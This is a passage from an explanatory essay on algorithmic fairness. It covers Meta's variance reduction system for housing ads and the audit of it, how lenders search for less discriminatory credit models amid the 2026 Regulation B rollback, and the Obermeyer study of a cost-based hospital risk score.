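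For race, the formula uses four groups: Black, Hispanic, White and everyone else. Suppose their eligible ratios are 15%, 20%, 55% and 10%, and their delivery ratios are 10%, 15%, 68% and 7%. The absolute differences add up to 26 percentage points, and the variance is half of that, 13%.

Meta's engineers defend this baseline in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), arguing that Meta's policies already restrict discriminatory targeting and that the eligible audience does not depend on the ranking algorithms. The second argument is correct about who belongs to the audience, but the eligible ratio also counts people by how many ads they recently saw, which depends partly on Meta's delivery system. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer from the nonprofit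 Upturn, calls for fairness goals that do not depend on past delivery.

The baseline also reflects the advertiser's choice of location. A landlord who advertises within 15 miles of a mostly White suburb gets a mostly White eligible audience, and the system is designed to reproduce that racial mix.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but estimates their race from surnames, zip codes and census statistics. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, gives the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. Meta combines these estimates over batches of impressions and adds random noise to the counts to make it harder to infer anything about an individual.

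### Changing the bid without individual labels

The system acts on the advertiser's bid by multiplying it by a further number:

Total value = advertiser bid × multiplier × estimated action rate + ad quality score

In the flat example, a multiplier of 1.5 raises the ad's total value for the man from 0.25 to 0.35, so the ad wins his auction. For the woman, a multiplier of 0.5 lowers the total value from 0.35 to 0.20, so the ad loses hers.

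A trained model called a controller decides whether to raise the bid. It receives a list of numbers summarizing the user's activity and a signal showing which groups have received too few or too many of the ad's impressions so far. It does not receive the user's sex or race. Another model, trained to predict ad clicks, produces the summary, and the engineers excluded inputs that directly contain protected traits or derive from them.

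The controller learns from the total reward for each batch of impressions. Suppose women have had too few impressions of an ad, and seven of the next ten go to women. The reward for that batch is 7 − 3 = 4, but the controller isn't told which seven users were women. Over many batches, it learns which activity summaries tend to appear in batches with high totals, and it raises the bid for users with similar summaries.

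This can work only if the summaries contain information about sex or race. The engineers removed the labels, but users' activity still allows a rough guess at both. The same kind of information can skew an ad's audience, and the controller uses it to counter that skew. The auction doesn't use anyone's recorded sex or race, but the system still treats users differently because of behaviour that correlates with those traits. This doesn't settle whether a similar approach would satisfy fair lending law.

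Timmaraju and colleagues trained one controller for sex and another for race. The system raises a housing ad's bid only if both controllers vote to raise it. The upward and downward multipliers are fixed. In past auctions, the upward multiplier would have moved a housing ad to first place about 40% of the time, and the downward one would have moved it to last place about 85% of the time.

Meta had two reasons not to add fairness to the label of its click model. It had no race labels for individuals, and variance is a property of a whole list. A recruiter's search tool can re-rank a finished list of candidates, but an ad's audience builds up one auction at a time, so the system has to keep measuring and correcting it. Meta trained the controller to reduce variance instead of writing the correction rule by hand. In this case, the fairness aim is both learned and added on top of the ranking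 model.

Meta tested the system in simulated auctions and then for two weeks in its live ad system. The table shows how much the system reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10%, among ads with at least 300 impressions.

| Adjustment | Sex, simulated | Sex, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Up and down | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

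Adding downward adjustments made the system considerably more effective. But lowering a bid only keeps someone from seeing an ad, and another advertiser's ad takes its place. Timmaraju and colleagues do not report what the changes cost advertisers or how many different people saw the ads.

### Targets and the outside reviewer

The settlement did not specify how far Meta had to reduce variance. In a joint letter to the court in January 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the targets the two sides had negotiated. Each target is the share of housing ads that must stay within a given variance.

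| Characteristic | Maximum variance | Over 1,000 impressions, by April 2023 | Over 1,000 impressions, by December 2023 | At least 300 impressions, by December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Sex | 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 56.8% |

Chance explains part of the lower targets for smaller ads. If each impression were equally likely to go to a man or a woman, about 7% of ads with 300 impressions would still have a variance above 5%, compared with about one in 700 ads with 1,000 impressions. Negotiation, rather than chance, explains why 19% of the larger ads are allowed to exceed 10% for race.

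The government concluded that the system would "substantially reduce" variance and called the agreement groundbreaking. Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, presented it in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) as one step in Meta's wider civil rights work. Austin wrote that the industry had not agreed on how to make algorithms fair but that Meta could not wait for a consensus. In October 2023 Meta voluntarily extended the system to American employment and credit ads and announced that it would soon cover housing and employment ads in Canada.

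The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. According to Austin, Guidehouse confirmed in its first two reports that Meta had met the targets. The firm had issued five reports by the end of 2024.

Imana and colleagues argue that this review is weak because Guidehouse recalculated variance from aggregated data that Meta supplied, ran no test ads and saw no information about costs. Guidehouse says its review also covered how Meta sampled eligible audiences, estimated race and added up impressions. Even so, a reviewer who depends on the company's records can check the calculations more easily than the accuracy of the records.

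### An audit with paired ads

Imana and colleagues, of Princeton University and the University of Southern California, tested the system from outside by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once with the "housing" label that advertisers must put on housing ads and once without it. Statements by Meta and the government imply that the label switches the system on.

Running a real housing ad without the label would have broken Meta's rules, so the researchers used six other ads. They expected one, for a hair product, to reach mostly Black women and another, for golf, to reach mostly White men. The other four were for two universities, insurance and a financial product.

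The researchers took the names for their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, so the researchers arranged the audiences in a way that let them infer race from location. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. Combining six ads, two characteristics and three audiences gave 36 pairs.

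The system reduced variance for race from above 10% in all 18 tests to below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 of them. There was less variance to correct for sex, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the system.

Meta does not publish eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system. This makes the test partly circular, because any set of results will tend to lie close to its own average. But circularity can't explain a change as large as the one in the hair product ad, whose audience was 60 to 65% Black without the system and 43 to 44% with it. Even if the eligible ratio were 50% instead of the estimated 42%, variance would still have fallen from 10–15% to 6–7%.

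The two copies of each ad went to different audiences so that they would not bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers for those audiences could therefore cause some of the difference within a pair, although repeating each test three times makes this a less likely explanation for such a consistent result.

The system also reduced ads' reach, meaning the number of different people who saw them. On average, the labelled copies reached 9.82% fewer people than the unlabelled copies and cost 12.02% more per person reached. With a fixed budget, these figures describe almost the same effect, because if $20 reaches 9.8% fewer people, each person costs about 11% more. Advertisers cannot see the multiplier or its effect on their costs. Landlords who cannot spend more to make up for the lost reach have a smaller audience.

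These campaigns ran for one day in one state, and the system took a few hours to start having an effect. Meta's own live tests took about two weeks to stabilize, so the costs could be higher or lower in longer campaigns.

The researchers also ran the hair product ad under the credit and employment labels, using three audiences for each. The people who saw it were 55 to 60% Black, much closer to the result with no label than to the result with the housing label. Variance stayed above 10% in every test. Tests of one ad cannot show how the voluntary versions perform in general, but the result suggests that Meta applied a looser standard where it had no agreed targets to meet.

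### What the targets leave out

Meta could meet the targets without giving more people a chance to see housing ads. Imana and colleagues trace this to three gaps in the terms.

The targets are based on impressions, not the number of people who see an ad. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, half of its impressions go to each sex. If the eligible audience is also split equally between the sexes, the ad's variance is zero, even though a hundred times as many men as women have seen it. The researchers recommend measuring reach instead.

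Every ad also counts equally towards the targets, however many people see it. The targets allow 19% of ads to exceed a variance of 10% for race, so Meta could in principle meet them without correcting its largest campaigns. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues used a sample of about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. The largest 19% of these ads accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. The largest 39%, the share allowed to exceed the 5% limit for race, accounted for 90.3%.

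The researchers do not show that Meta treats large campaigns differently. The Justice Department says the system operates on all housing ads, and housing ads may vary less in size than political ones. But a reviewer who checks only the share of ads within the limit would not notice if the failures were concentrated among the largest campaigns. Imana and colleagues suggest separate targets for campaigns of different sizes, which would close this gap without changing the auction.

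The third gap concerns levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-served group worse off without benefiting anyone else. Suppose the eligible audience is half women and half men, and an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men, once each. Meta could move 100 impressions from women to men, so that the ad reaches 500 of each, or withhold the ad from 200 women, so that it reaches 400 of each. Both options reduce the variance from 10% to zero, but with the second, 200 fewer people see the ad and no additional men see it.

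The audit found signs of levelling down. In four of the six tests with the hair product ad, both groups had lower reach with the system than without it. In a fifth, one group lost a substantial part of its reach without a corresponding gain for the other. The product was probably meant for the group that the system cut back in these tests. The tests therefore show how the system can equalize an audience, but they do not measure its effect on people looking for homes. Imana and colleagues propose barring the system from reducing an ad's total impressions, or changing the pricing so that Meta bears part of the cost.

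Ebadolahi, who wrote with feedback from two of the researchers, adds that the system covers only sex and race. The Fair Housing Act also prohibits discrimination based on other traits, such as disability and national origin. Checking sex and race separately can also miss disparities that affect combinations of the two. An ad shown to 50 White women and 50 Black men is split equally by sex and by race, but no Black women or White men have seen it.

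### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues then tested a simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. In the great majority of another 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people, and this held for Black, White, male and female users. They also cost less per person reached.

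The researchers conclude that the loss of reach comes from Meta's design and is not required for fairness. The results only partly support this. Splitting a budget divides the money by group, but it also replaces one campaign with four small ones, which may get cheap impressions more easily. Running four $5 campaigns on randomly chosen quarters of the same audience would show how much of the gain comes from each change. The researchers also acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, because some groups cost more to reach than others.

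The method would also be hard to use for real housing ads. Meta does not let housing advertisers target by sex or race, and most advertisers would not know these traits of users anyway. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers, using the race estimates it already makes. But the settlement limited those estimates to aggregate measurements, and splitting a budget requires assigning each person to a group. The split would also openly use race to decide which campaign a person can see, while Meta's system keeps individual labels out of the auction. This open use of race makes the budget split easier to understand and audit, but may also make it harder to defend legally.

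### Whether the system still runs

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Meta does not appear to have announced since then whether it still uses the system. As of November 2025, the court docket showed no order after the judge approved the targets in January 2023. Austin's announcement remained online after the end date, without a notice that the system had ended.

Advertisers still have to declare their housing ads. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a developer guide updated in May 2026, forbids them to choose an audience by sex or zip code, or to target a radius of less than 15 miles in the United States. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a copy of a Meta help page on 27 August that still treated housing as a special category. Neither page mentions the Variance Reduction System. The category is poor evidence that the system is still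 in use, because Meta introduced the category in 2019, more than three years before the system.

Meta may also have kept the system but relaxed it, as the audit's results for credit and employment ads suggest it could. Outsiders can check without Meta's help by repeating all 36 pairs of ads, which would cost $1,440 at the original budgets. If the copies labelled as housing no longer had a more balanced audience than the others, that would probably mean Meta had switched the system off or weakened it.

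## Credit models under fair lending law

Meta's system can correct an ad's audience from one auction to the next. American lenders have much less freedom to correct credit decisions as they make them, so they mostly pursue equal access when they build and choose the model.

A lender trains a credit model on records of past borrowers to predict whether an applicant will default (fail to repay), then approves applicants whose predicted risk is low enough. Each training label records what one borrower did with one loan, so it contains no information about the lender's decisions as a whole, such as whether women and men get loans at similar rates. Predicting default more accurately can widen or narrow the gap between two groups, and training doesn't favor either result. Lenders also observe repayment only for people they approved, so their records contain little evidence about the kinds of applicants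 they used to reject.

### Why lenders do not correct scores by race

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction. It first covered sex and marital status, and Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and other grounds in 1976. The Fair Housing Act also applies to mortgages and other housing credit. For decades, federal regulators treated both laws as prohibiting disparate impact as well as disparate treatment.

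A lender whose model approves few Hispanic applicants therefore cannot add 15 points to their scores, because that would be disparate treatment. Setting a separate approval threshold for each group, a method covered in a later section, would also be disparate treatment.

Congress allowed one exception, for special purpose credit programs. These let a lender with a written plan reserve credit for a group whose members would probably not get it on ordinary terms.

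Outside such programs, disparate impact law still gave lenders a reason to narrow the gap. A plaintiff must show that a neutral practice produces a disparity. If the lender responds with a business justification, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same business interest. For a credit model, that alternative is often another model that predicts default about as well with less disparity. The lender uses data on race or sex only to compare finished models.

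### What fair lending teams test

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is the first empirical account of how lenders handle fair lending. It draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organizations. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending unit.

These teams usually begin by sorting models by risk. They examine a model that decides who gets a loan more closely than one that hardly affects consumers. To guard against disparate treatment, reviewers then exclude protected traits from the model's inputs, ask whether each remaining input has a sensible connection to creditworthiness, and look for inputs that correlate so strongly with a protected trait that they could stand in for it. Some lenders keep a red list of banned inputs, a yellow list of inputs that need more analysis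 and a green list of accepted ones.

The riskiest models also go through a disparate impact test. One common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides a protected group's approval rate by the comparison group's. Outside mortgages, lenders generally don't have applicants' self-reported race, so many estimate it with the surname and address method that Meta uses. The tests tend to cover only race and sex. An engineer told the researchers that firms were "not very interested" in testing for other protected traits because regulators accepted the firms' existing practices.

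One lender compares its model's predictions with each group's past default rate. If the model does not widen the historical gap between groups, the lender considers it low risk. This checks how well the model predicts default, but not whether an equally accurate model would approve more people from the disadvantaged group.

### How lenders search for alternatives

When a model fails the test, most lenders use "drop-one" analysis to look for an alternative. They remove one input, retrain the model, measure accuracy and disparity again, and repeat this for each input. A model with 50 inputs yields only 50 alternatives. In a complex model, the remaining inputs may also contain much of the same information as the one removed. One engineer called drop-one "an old school method" that no longer works.

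A few lenders search far more widely. They train thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings, then choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1 or 2% of the best. At one firm, engineers used demographic results to decide which candidate to try next. Its lawyers accepted this because it kept demographic data at "arm's length" from the training of each model.

A wide search can succeed because many models predict the same outcome about equally well. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, trained between 250 and 464 usable models on each of three public datasets. On mortgage data from Boston, one candidate was more accurate and less unequal than the baseline model. They deliberately chose a baseline that left room for improvement, but they argue this is realistic because a search for accuracy alone rarely finds a model that also does well on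 fairness. Some candidates used corrections that a lender might not be allowed to apply.

Many lenders also keep the people who build models away from the fairness results. A second team holds the demographic data, runs the tests and sends a model back if it fails. According to one engineer, the builders "would just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its builders a tool that estimates disparity but limits how often they can run it. A lawyer there worried that someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic data.

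Lenders often add fairness late, even when they know how to include it earlier, because they fear a disparate treatment claim. Black and colleagues disagree that the law requires lenders to keep demographic data entirely out of model development. They consider this fear a practical obstacle because it leads lenders to choose weaker methods.

### A choice between two models

Suppose a lender has built two models and tested them on the same past loans and recent applications. Model A is its current choice, and Model B came from a search for alternatives. All the figures are invented.

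| | Accuracy | Women approved | Men approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88.0% | 48% | 60% | 0.80 |
| Model B | 86.8% | 54% | 59% | 0.92 |

Gillis and colleagues cite a suggestion that a gap in loan approvals matters in practice if the ratio of the two groups' approval rates is below 0.90. The ratio of women's to men's approval rates is below 0.90 for Model A but not for Model B. For every 1,000 women and 1,000 men who apply, Model B approves 60 more women and 10 fewer men than Model A.

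Whether Model B counts as an alternative depends on how much accuracy the lender would lose by using it. Regulators never set a limit. Gillis and colleagues report three rules of thumb that lenders use: a loss of no more than one or two percentage points, accuracy within the current model's confidence interval, or accuracy higher than that of an earlier version of the lender's system. Some lenders interviewed accepted no loss. The table applies these standards to Model B, assuming that the previous version had an accuracy of 86.0%.

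| Standard | Does Model B qualify? |
|---|---|
| Loses at most 2 points | Yes |
| Loses at most 1 point | No |
| Within Model A's 95% interval, 2,000 test loans (86.6% to 89.4%) | Yes |
| Within Model A's 95% interval, 10,000 test loans (87.4% to 88.6%) | No |
| Better than the previous version | Yes |
| Loses nothing | No |

The confidence interval narrows as the lender tests on more loans, so under this rule a large bank could reject a model that a small one would have to consider, even though both would lose the same amount of accuracy. The interval measures how uncertain the lender is about Model A's accuracy, which has little to do with how much accuracy the business could lose without serious harm.

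Accuracy is also a crude measure of cost. Model B makes 12 more wrong predictions per 1,000 loans. If a default costs the lender $5,000 and turning away a good borrower costs it $500 in profit, the extra mistakes cost $6,000 if they are all good borrowers turned away and $60,000 if they are all defaults. Some of the lenders interviewed forecast the loss in dollars, while others used accuracy or one of several statistical measures.

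### How often lenders adopt the fairer model

Interviews by Black and colleagues show that a lender may not use a less discriminatory model even after finding one. The fair lending team advises the business side, which makes the decision. An executive can conclude that the alternative costs too much, keep the original and accept the legal risk. Black and colleagues give no figure for how often a less discriminatory model replaces the original, although their interview guide for engineers included that question.

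Lenders often tolerate very little loss in predictive performance. One interviewee described modellers whose baseline scored 0.50 on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers, and who would not consider an alternative that scored 0.49. The interviewee pointed out that lenders may let the performance of a model in use decline by 2.5 or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why a similar loss was unacceptable when it reduced disparity.

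I think this is a good argument against requiring zero loss, but it does not prove that a lender should accept a 5% loss. Retraining reverses the decline in an ageing model, but the loss from choosing Model B would remain and add to any later decline.

Some searches for alternative models may have had little chance of changing the result. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator said that many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of a search that would satisfy an examiner. Lenders often prepare a memo that lists the alternatives they found and explains why they did not use them. One lawyer's firm often skipped the statistical test if a model used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could defend the model as common practice.

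### Why government examinations mattered

The interviewees who worked in fair lending were more concerned about examiners than about lawsuits. Financial regulators can routinely inspect a lender's models without a complaint, whereas the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law acts almost entirely on complaints. A lawyer at one lender said that "we go through fair lending exams all the time", and that the firm documented its searches mainly to avoid an unpleasant exam.

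Examinations would plausibly work better than complaints here because a woman whom Model A rejects knows only that the lender turned her down. She does not see the ratio of 0.80 and cannot know that Model B exists, whereas an examiner can ask the lender about both.

The evidence is what people said about their own motives. Black and colleagues interviewed nobody from a smaller lender or a state regulator, and they acknowledge that legal caution may have shaped the answers. They also didn't measure whether examined lenders approve loans more equally. The interviews are good evidence that examinations led lenders to set up teams and run tests, but weaker evidence that examinations changed who got credit.

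### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had referred to an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* quotes the old official commentary, which allowed a practice with a disproportionate effect only if it met a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met as well by means with less disparate impact. The search for less discriminatory models followed from this test.

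On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that deletes the test and states that the Act does not recognize it. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule took effect on 21 July and carries out an April 2025 presidential order against disparate impact liability. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special purpose programs at for-profit lenders.

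The legal reasoning in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) starts with the text of the Act, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a protected trait. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, relying heavily on wording in that law about the consequences of actions. The CFPB found no such wording in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

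The older regulation relied instead on the Act's legislative history. A Senate report from 1976 stated that courts and agencies could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and should use the employment cases as guides. The CFPB concluded that this history did not make up for the absence of similar language in the Act.

It added two policy arguments. Lenders uncertain about the effects of a new method might avoid useful innovations. They might also try to reduce their liability by considering protected traits when they develop their policies, which would defeat the purpose of the Act. The second argument applies directly to model selection, because a lender that chooses Model B for its approval ratio has taken sex into account, even though no applicant's sex affects her score. The two sides disagree about whether that resembles adding points to individual scores or merely checks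 a neutral rule for unnecessary harm.

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed the change. Critics argued that the statute's text, its legislative history and fifty years of practice supported disparate impact claims. They also argued that such claims matter more as lenders adopt complex models, because a model can produce a large disparity that no one intended.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act permits disparate impact claims. The CFPB wrote in its proposal that no other court had specifically ruled on the question, but Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that the Act prohibits disparate impact. The CFPB acknowledged that courts ultimately decide what a statute means, so its rule changes the regulation but does not settle whether the Act permits these claims.

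### The lawsuits

On 27 May 2026, two advocacy groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026) describes both companies as fair lending compliance firms. The companies have a commercial interest in the old rule, since lenders with no duty to search for alternatives have less reason to hire them.

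The plaintiffs argue that the rule is arbitrary, conflicts with the Act, exceeds the CFPB's authority and was issued without following the required procedure. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also argue that the rule is invalid because of how the CFPB's acting director was appointed. A court that accepted the claims about procedure or the appointment could strike down the rule without deciding whether the Act covers disparate impact.

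The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit in federal district court in Boston on 29 October, according to their lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Neither court appears to have issued a decision on the rule by early December 2026.

### What the Fair Housing Act and state laws still cover

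Mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB cannot end that liability by amending Regulation B, because the liability comes from a different statute and a Supreme Court decision. However, the president's order tells federal agencies to avoid using disparate impact liability as far as possible, so borrowers may have to rely more on private lawsuits. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, an article for lenders, advises them to continue disparate impact analysis, since many state laws also require attention to it.

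In September, 14 state attorneys general said in guidance that they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights laws, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If a court accepted that argument broadly, lenders might no longer be free to choose Model B for its approval ratio. A narrower ruling could forbid adjustments to individual scores without restricting model selection.

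State consumer protection laws offer another possible route. Every state prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, although seven exempt most lenders. Under the federal unfairness test, a practice is unlawful if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Gillis and colleagues translate this test into a trade-off between accuracy and disparity. The strictest version they try requires the approval gap to shrink by at least four points for each point of accuracy lost. Model B would pass because it narrows the gap by seven points and loses 1.2 points of accuracy.

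The legal standard for unfair practices could favour a fairer model that every rule of thumb about accuracy would exclude, but it has little legal history in discrimination cases. In 2023 a federal court struck down the CFPB's change to its examination manual that treated discrimination as an unfair practice.

### What happens to the search when the law changes

The two main parts of a fair lending programme, reviewing a model's inputs and searching for a less discriminatory model, depended on different legal duties. Lenders still have to review inputs because disparate treatment is still illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The search depended on disparate impact, and it no longer has a basis in Regulation B for credit cards, car loans and other credit unrelated to housing.

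It had lost some of its practical support before July. Black and colleagues describe an earlier CFPB memo that ruled out bias assessments "based solely on statistical evidence", which in effect ended the agency's review of disparate impact. The CFPB's discretion over examinations had made them effective, but it also allowed the agency to stop them without a change in the law.

The end of the duty does not change a model already in use. If the lender in the example adopted Model B in 2025, applicants in August 2026 got the same scores as they would have got in June. An operator can switch off a filter in a day, but the effect of model selection lasts until the lender replaces the model. If the lender then compares new candidates only on accuracy, the ratio may drift back towards 0.80 without anyone deleting a fairness rule from the code, which never contained one.

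Training the model for equal access would not have protected that aim much better, because a lender can remove a fairness term from the training loss at the next retraining as easily as it can skip a search. The interviews suggest that many lenders would have little reason to continue without the legal risk. One lawyer said that without it "we wouldn't even do this review", and another warned that voluntary testing can itself create legal risk. But a national lender still has to deal with state laws, and a court could restore the old rule. The interviews predate the rule change, so they do not show what lenders have done since.

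Researchers can track mortgage approvals by race because lenders must publish data on individual loans. Credit cards and car loans have no comparable public record, so outsiders may also struggle to track approvals by race for these products, which are among those for which the 2026 rule removed the most protection.

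## A hospital risk score that ranked patients by cost

Researchers in American health care reduced a racial disparity by changing the outcome that a model predicted, whereas fair lending teams usually keep the outcome and look for a fairer model of it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial score that selected patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems try to reserve them for the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year.

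The model used a year of insurance claims, which included each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and health systems treated the forecast as a measure of need. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. Other patients above the 55th were referred to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

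### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

The study covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black insured primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had the model's inputs, scores and training target, as well as the patients' later bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. Outsiders can rarely get this data for a commercial system.

A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. This score was roughly calibrated for cost. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 on average for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

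Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score was not calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score.

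The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poor transport, inflexible jobs, mistrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

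Suppose each chronic condition leads to $10,000 of spending on a White patient and $8,000 on a Black patient. At a forecast of $40,000, a White patient would then have four conditions and a Black patient five. A more accurate cost model would not close this gap, because the model correctly predicts a real difference in spending.

### Two different corrections

In a simulation, the researchers replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, which is the study's best-known result.

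This shows how much illness the score missed, but no hospital could use the procedure to rank patients. It relied on each patient's race and on health data from the year the model was meant to predict. It also only replaced White patients with Black ones, so it left sick White patients below the threshold, including some whom a ranking by illness alone would have moved above it.

The researchers then trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models had the same kinds of inputs, again without race, but different training targets. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

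| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. Later accounts sometimes confuse this result with the simulation's. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that changing the target raised the share to 46.5%, which is the simulation's figure.

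The model trained on illness captured about a quarter less of total spending than the model trained on cost, but almost as much of avoidable costs (18.2% against 18.7%). A health system that wanted to prevent emergencies would therefore have lost little by ranking patients by illness.

The original model probably left illness out of its target because of convenience and custom. Insurers already record costs in a single, well-measured number, the programmes aim partly to save money, and the rest of the industry also predicted cost. None of the five hypotheses from the first section explains the omission well. Records of illness were plentiful, and diagnoses were even among the model's inputs. Besides leaving out equal treatment, the target failed to measure the need that the score was supposed to predict.

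### Re-ranking on top of the cost score

Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected the ranking. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the doctors' choices with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places, equal to 1.3% of the sample. Two of the simulations kept the original score's percentile bands and the rate at which doctors had enrolled patients from each band.

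| How the places are filled | Black patients | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual choices | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random within each band | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health within each band | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

According to the paper, doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% is not statistically significant. The patients they enrolled were no sicker than patients chosen at random from the same bands. The simulations leave out practical matters that also affect enrolment, such as which clinic a patient attends, so they do not prove that the doctors chose badly.

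The third row is more relevant to adding aims on top of a model, because the cost score stays in place and a second model re-ranks patients within each band. This re-ranking produced about four fifths of the increase in Black patients that came from ranking everyone by predicted health. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a model of illness, which a health system could have used either to replace the cost score or to adjust it. Replacing the score still found more of the sickest patients, because re-ranking within a band cannot help patients whom the cost score put in a band with few places.

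A better training target avoids three problems that come with a rule that has no measure of illness, such as adding the same number of points to every Black patient's score. The added points could have equalized the averages, but they would not have shown which Black patients were ill. They would also not have helped a White patient whose spending was low because of living far from a clinic. And the hospital would have had to use each patient's race to calculate the score, which could be disparate treatment.

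### The manufacturer's new target

The researchers contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the study on national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients.

The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the cost target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. That total adds up differences across all scores, so the gap among enrolled patients would not necessarily shrink by 84%. When the paper appeared, they planned to include similar improvements in a future version.

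Someone still has to decide how much weight the new index gives to predicted cost relative to predicted illness, just as the operator in the four-post example had to weigh harm against clicks. Training on the index puts that decision in the label, where it is harder to see than the published weights officials use to allocate donor organs.

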